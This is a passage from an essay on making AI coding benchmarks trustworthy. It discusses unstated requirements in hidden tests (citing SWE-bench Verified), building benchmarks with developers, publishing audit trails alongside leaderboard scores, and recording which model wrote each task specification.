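Developers' discussions can also help readers tell deliberate choices from accidents. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes a task in the original SWE-bench whose hidden test required a warning with an exact message. The issue didn't mention the warning, and the developers had settled on its wording in a pull request discussion that the solver couldn't see. Someone reading only the test might have thought the wording was arbitrary, but the discussion showed that the developers had considered it. A fair description would still need to state the wording, because no solver could guess it exactly.

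Many individual functions will lack such records. Benchmark builders could mark these functions as unconfirmed instead of asking a model to supply a reason. They could also ask the developers about a sample of them, preferably soon after they wrote the code.

Experienced developers could also build new benchmarks specifically to test models, as OpenAI called for after auditing SWE-Bench Pro. The people who decide what the software should do could then write that down before anyone writes the code, as ClassEval did on a small scale. This would cost more than reusing existing projects, and invented needs might be less realistic, but the benchmark's builders would know whom to ask when a requirement is unclear.

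### Publishing the evidence with the score

People who use a benchmark can't judge its repairs unless the builders publish them. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, proposes a norm of "no leaderboard without an audit trail". With each score, the publisher would report:

- how people reviewed the benchmark and what they removed
- which unstated details the tests require
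- what the builders did to prevent solutions from leaking
- how much uncertainty remains
- a second score on any part of the benchmark that is cleaner than the rest

Ganhotra would apply the same standard to companies' internal benchmarks, whose tasks outsiders can't inspect. OpenAI published the overall findings of its two audits but not its labels for individual tasks. Without those details, other researchers can't exclude the tasks it judged faulty and recalculate old scores.

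A useful history of a model-written description would also include the writer model, its prompt, the records it saw and every later revision. BOBA-Bench comes close, since Cuadron and Gupta published the prompt, the specifications, the hidden tests and the developers' solutions. Anyone can therefore check whether incidental details of the tests became requirements. But they didn't record which model wrote each specification, so nobody can use the benchmark to check whether solver models do better on descriptions written by their own model family.
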